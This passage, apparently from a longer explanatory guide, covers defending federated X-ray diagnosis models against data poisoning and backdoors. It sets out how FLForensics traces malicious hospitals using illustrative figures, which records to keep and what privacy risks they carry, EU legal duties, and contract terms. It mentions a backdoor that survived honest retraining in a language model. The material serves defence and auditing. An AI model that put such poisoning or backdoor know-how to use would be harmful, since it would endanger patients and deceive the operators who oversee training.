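The sum covers the saved rounds in which $i$ took part. Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ with the wrong label as the target, $g_t^i$ is the participant's update and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. A positive score means that the participant's updates made the wrong label more likely.

With this score alone, FLForensics would also flag honest hospitals. For example, a screening clinic whose patients are mostly healthy pushes the model towards "healthy" for every image, including the one with the trigger. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score for a random image with the same label. The invented figures below show how the two scores together distinguish malicious hospitals from honest ones.

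| Hospital | Score on the triggered X-ray | Score on a random image | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, malicious | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Honest screening clinic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Honest ward with very sick patients | −0.2 | −0.2 | Already cleared |

The method groups participants with similar scores and rules out any group whose average first score is not positive. It then compares each remaining group's ratio with the ratio for all of them combined, which here is $1.0/1.9 \approx 0.53$. D's ratio is below that value and the clinic's isn't, so FLForensics flags only D.

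Jia and colleagues tested the method on five data sets against three kinds of attack, mostly with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. In the main results, it wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. With only the first score, it would have wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of honest participants on CIFAR-10. Saving 150 rounds of CIFAR-10 updates took 15 GB of storage.

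They then took one of the cases in which tracing had missed some attackers and retrained a model without the accused participants. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly.

Attackers who poisoned only some rounds were harder to trace. When each attacker had a 20% chance of poisoning any given round, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers. Jia and colleagues point out that the attack was also weaker, succeeding only 20% of the time. A hospital would still consider a 20% chance of hiding pneumonia a serious fault.

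An ordinary mistake is the more worrying case for the hospitals, because the method could wrongly identify a culprit when an unpoisoned model misreads a difficult X-ray. The threshold is a weighted average of the suspicious groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. Jia and colleagues propose an extra check that treats the error as ordinary when the two scores are similar in every suspicious group. The operator should run that check before accusing anyone.

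With twelve participants, the grouping step also has very little data, and Jia and colleagues did not test federations that small. Even a correct accusation shows only that a hospital's updates caused the error, not whether its managers, an intruder or a faulty scanner was to blame.

### What the operator can keep instead of images

Recovery and tracing both depend on records, some of which reveal facts about patients. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is one of the less revealing records. It is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different number. If the operator stores the fingerprint of every X-ray in D's delivery, D can't later pass off a cleaned-up set to an auditor as the original. Storing one fingerprint per image, instead of one for the whole delivery, lets a hospital erase one patient's X-ray and still prove that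 the rest are unchanged.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | When a fault first appeared | Who caused it, if several hospitals trained together | Training images that the model has memorised |
| Individual updates | Which participant pushed the model towards an error | Whether the participant meant to | Images or patients from one identified hospital |
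| Summary statistics, such as average features for each diagnosis | Whether a hospital's new delivery differs from its earlier ones | Whether individual labels are correct | Details of individuals, when a group is very small |
| Fingerprints | Whether a resent image matches the one delivered | Whether the original was honest | Whether a particular X-ray was in the delivery, to anyone who has a copy |
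| Contribution logs | Who sent what, when, and which checkpoint came before it | Whether the sender described its data truthfully | Staff names and the size of a hospital's caseload |

Checkpoints and updates carry the greatest privacy risk. REMINDER describes attacks that start from a model's outputs or gradients and search for an input that would produce them. The risk is greater when the model fits its training data too closely. An update reveals more than a checkpoint because it comes from one hospital's patients at one moment.

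Cao and colleagues discuss when stored updates add to this risk. Storing them exposes the whole history to an intruder who arrives after training, whereas an intruder who controls the server during training sees the updates anyway. The hospitals could reduce this exposure by encrypting old updates, dividing the key among several members and deleting the updates on an agreed date.

### Binding duties and official advice

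The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long anyone may keep patient data from hospitals in the European Union. X-rays remain personal data if a hospital replaces patients' names with codes that it can still trace back to them. Article 5 sets no number of days, but it requires organisations to keep data in identifiable form no longer than their purpose requires. An operator could therefore argue for keeping a delivery until it has finished checking for poison, provided it states that purpose in advance and sets an end date. It would struggle to justify keeping deliveries permanently in case an attack is discovered later.

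Article 17 gives patients a right to erasure in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. It has exceptions, including for legal claims and some scientific research, and does not mention trained models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. The hospitals should therefore assume that checkpoints and updates may count as personal data too.

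The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires them to manage their training data, including by recording where it came from and looking for gaps and biases. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An X-ray system would probably belong to the later group, as a medical device, but the GDPR already applies.

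Other official documents, such as NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, are only advice. One of the taxonomy's simpler suggestions is that data publishers release fingerprints so that recipients can check what they download. In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data came from, signing it digitally, checking fingerprints and deleting it securely. These steps would expose tampering between a hospital and the operator, but not poisoned images that D had signed itself. The hospitals can make any of this advice binding on one another by writing it into their agreement.

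### Terms for the supplier agreement

The experiments point to six terms that the hospitals should settle before the first delivery:

1. **Each hospital keeps its own images for a fixed period and agrees to resend them or retrain if another supplier proves malicious.** Models that Cao and colleagues rebuilt from stored updates alone did little better than guessing.
2. **The operator deletes a delivery only after checking it and training on the next one.** Poisoned validation images can hide the damage, as Pawlak and colleagues found, and Hu and Duan's detector needs consecutive tasks.
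3. **The operator saves and fingerprints the model before and after every task.** Later honest training can leave a backdoor intact, as it did in Cui and colleagues' language model.
4. **Every hospital tests each new version on its own private images, even after it has stopped contributing.** Kang and colleagues' attack did its damage only on past tasks.
5. **The agreement limits each hospital's weight in a federated average.** A cap on each participant's data worked well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests.
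6. **Nobody excludes a hospital on the strength of a score alone, and a suspected hospital does not carry out its own removal.** FLForensics accused some honest participants, and Halimi and colleagues' method works only if the departing participant follows instructions. An independent radiologist should examine a sample of the images whose fingerprints match the original delivery.
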